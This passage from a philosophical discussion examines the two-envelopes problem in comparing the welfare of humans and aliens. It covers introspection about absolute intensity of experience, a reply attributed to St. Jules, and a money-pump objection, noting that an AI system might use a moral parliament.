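Applying this solution to feelings would require a probability distribution for how intense human experience might have been before anyone had any. One participant in the discussion says nobody seems to have tried this, and doubts that it makes sense. In the two-envelopes example, on the scale that fixes the mind's value, a human's range is 2,000 times as large if the second theory is true as if the first is. Anyone who could detect that difference by introspection would know which theory was true, but nobody can. A critic could conclude that people learn by introspection only how their experiences compare with each other, not an absolute amount to hold fixed. St. Jules could answer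 that the experience is the same on either theory. His answer seems better when the theories are rival explanations of the same feeling, because neither then gives any reason to think that a pricked finger would hurt 2,000 times as much if that theory were true.

Another objection concerns someone who has lost all memory of their experiences and doesn't know what human or alien welfare is like. They should be indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so they might pay a penny to switch to the human. Once they experience human life and adopt a human unit, they will pay two pennies to switch back, a loss they could have predicted. One reply in the same discussion is that people never face this sequence, because they begin with human experience and use it as their unit from the start. According to this reply, an AI system could face it, but could then use a moral parliament or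 another method that needs no common unit.
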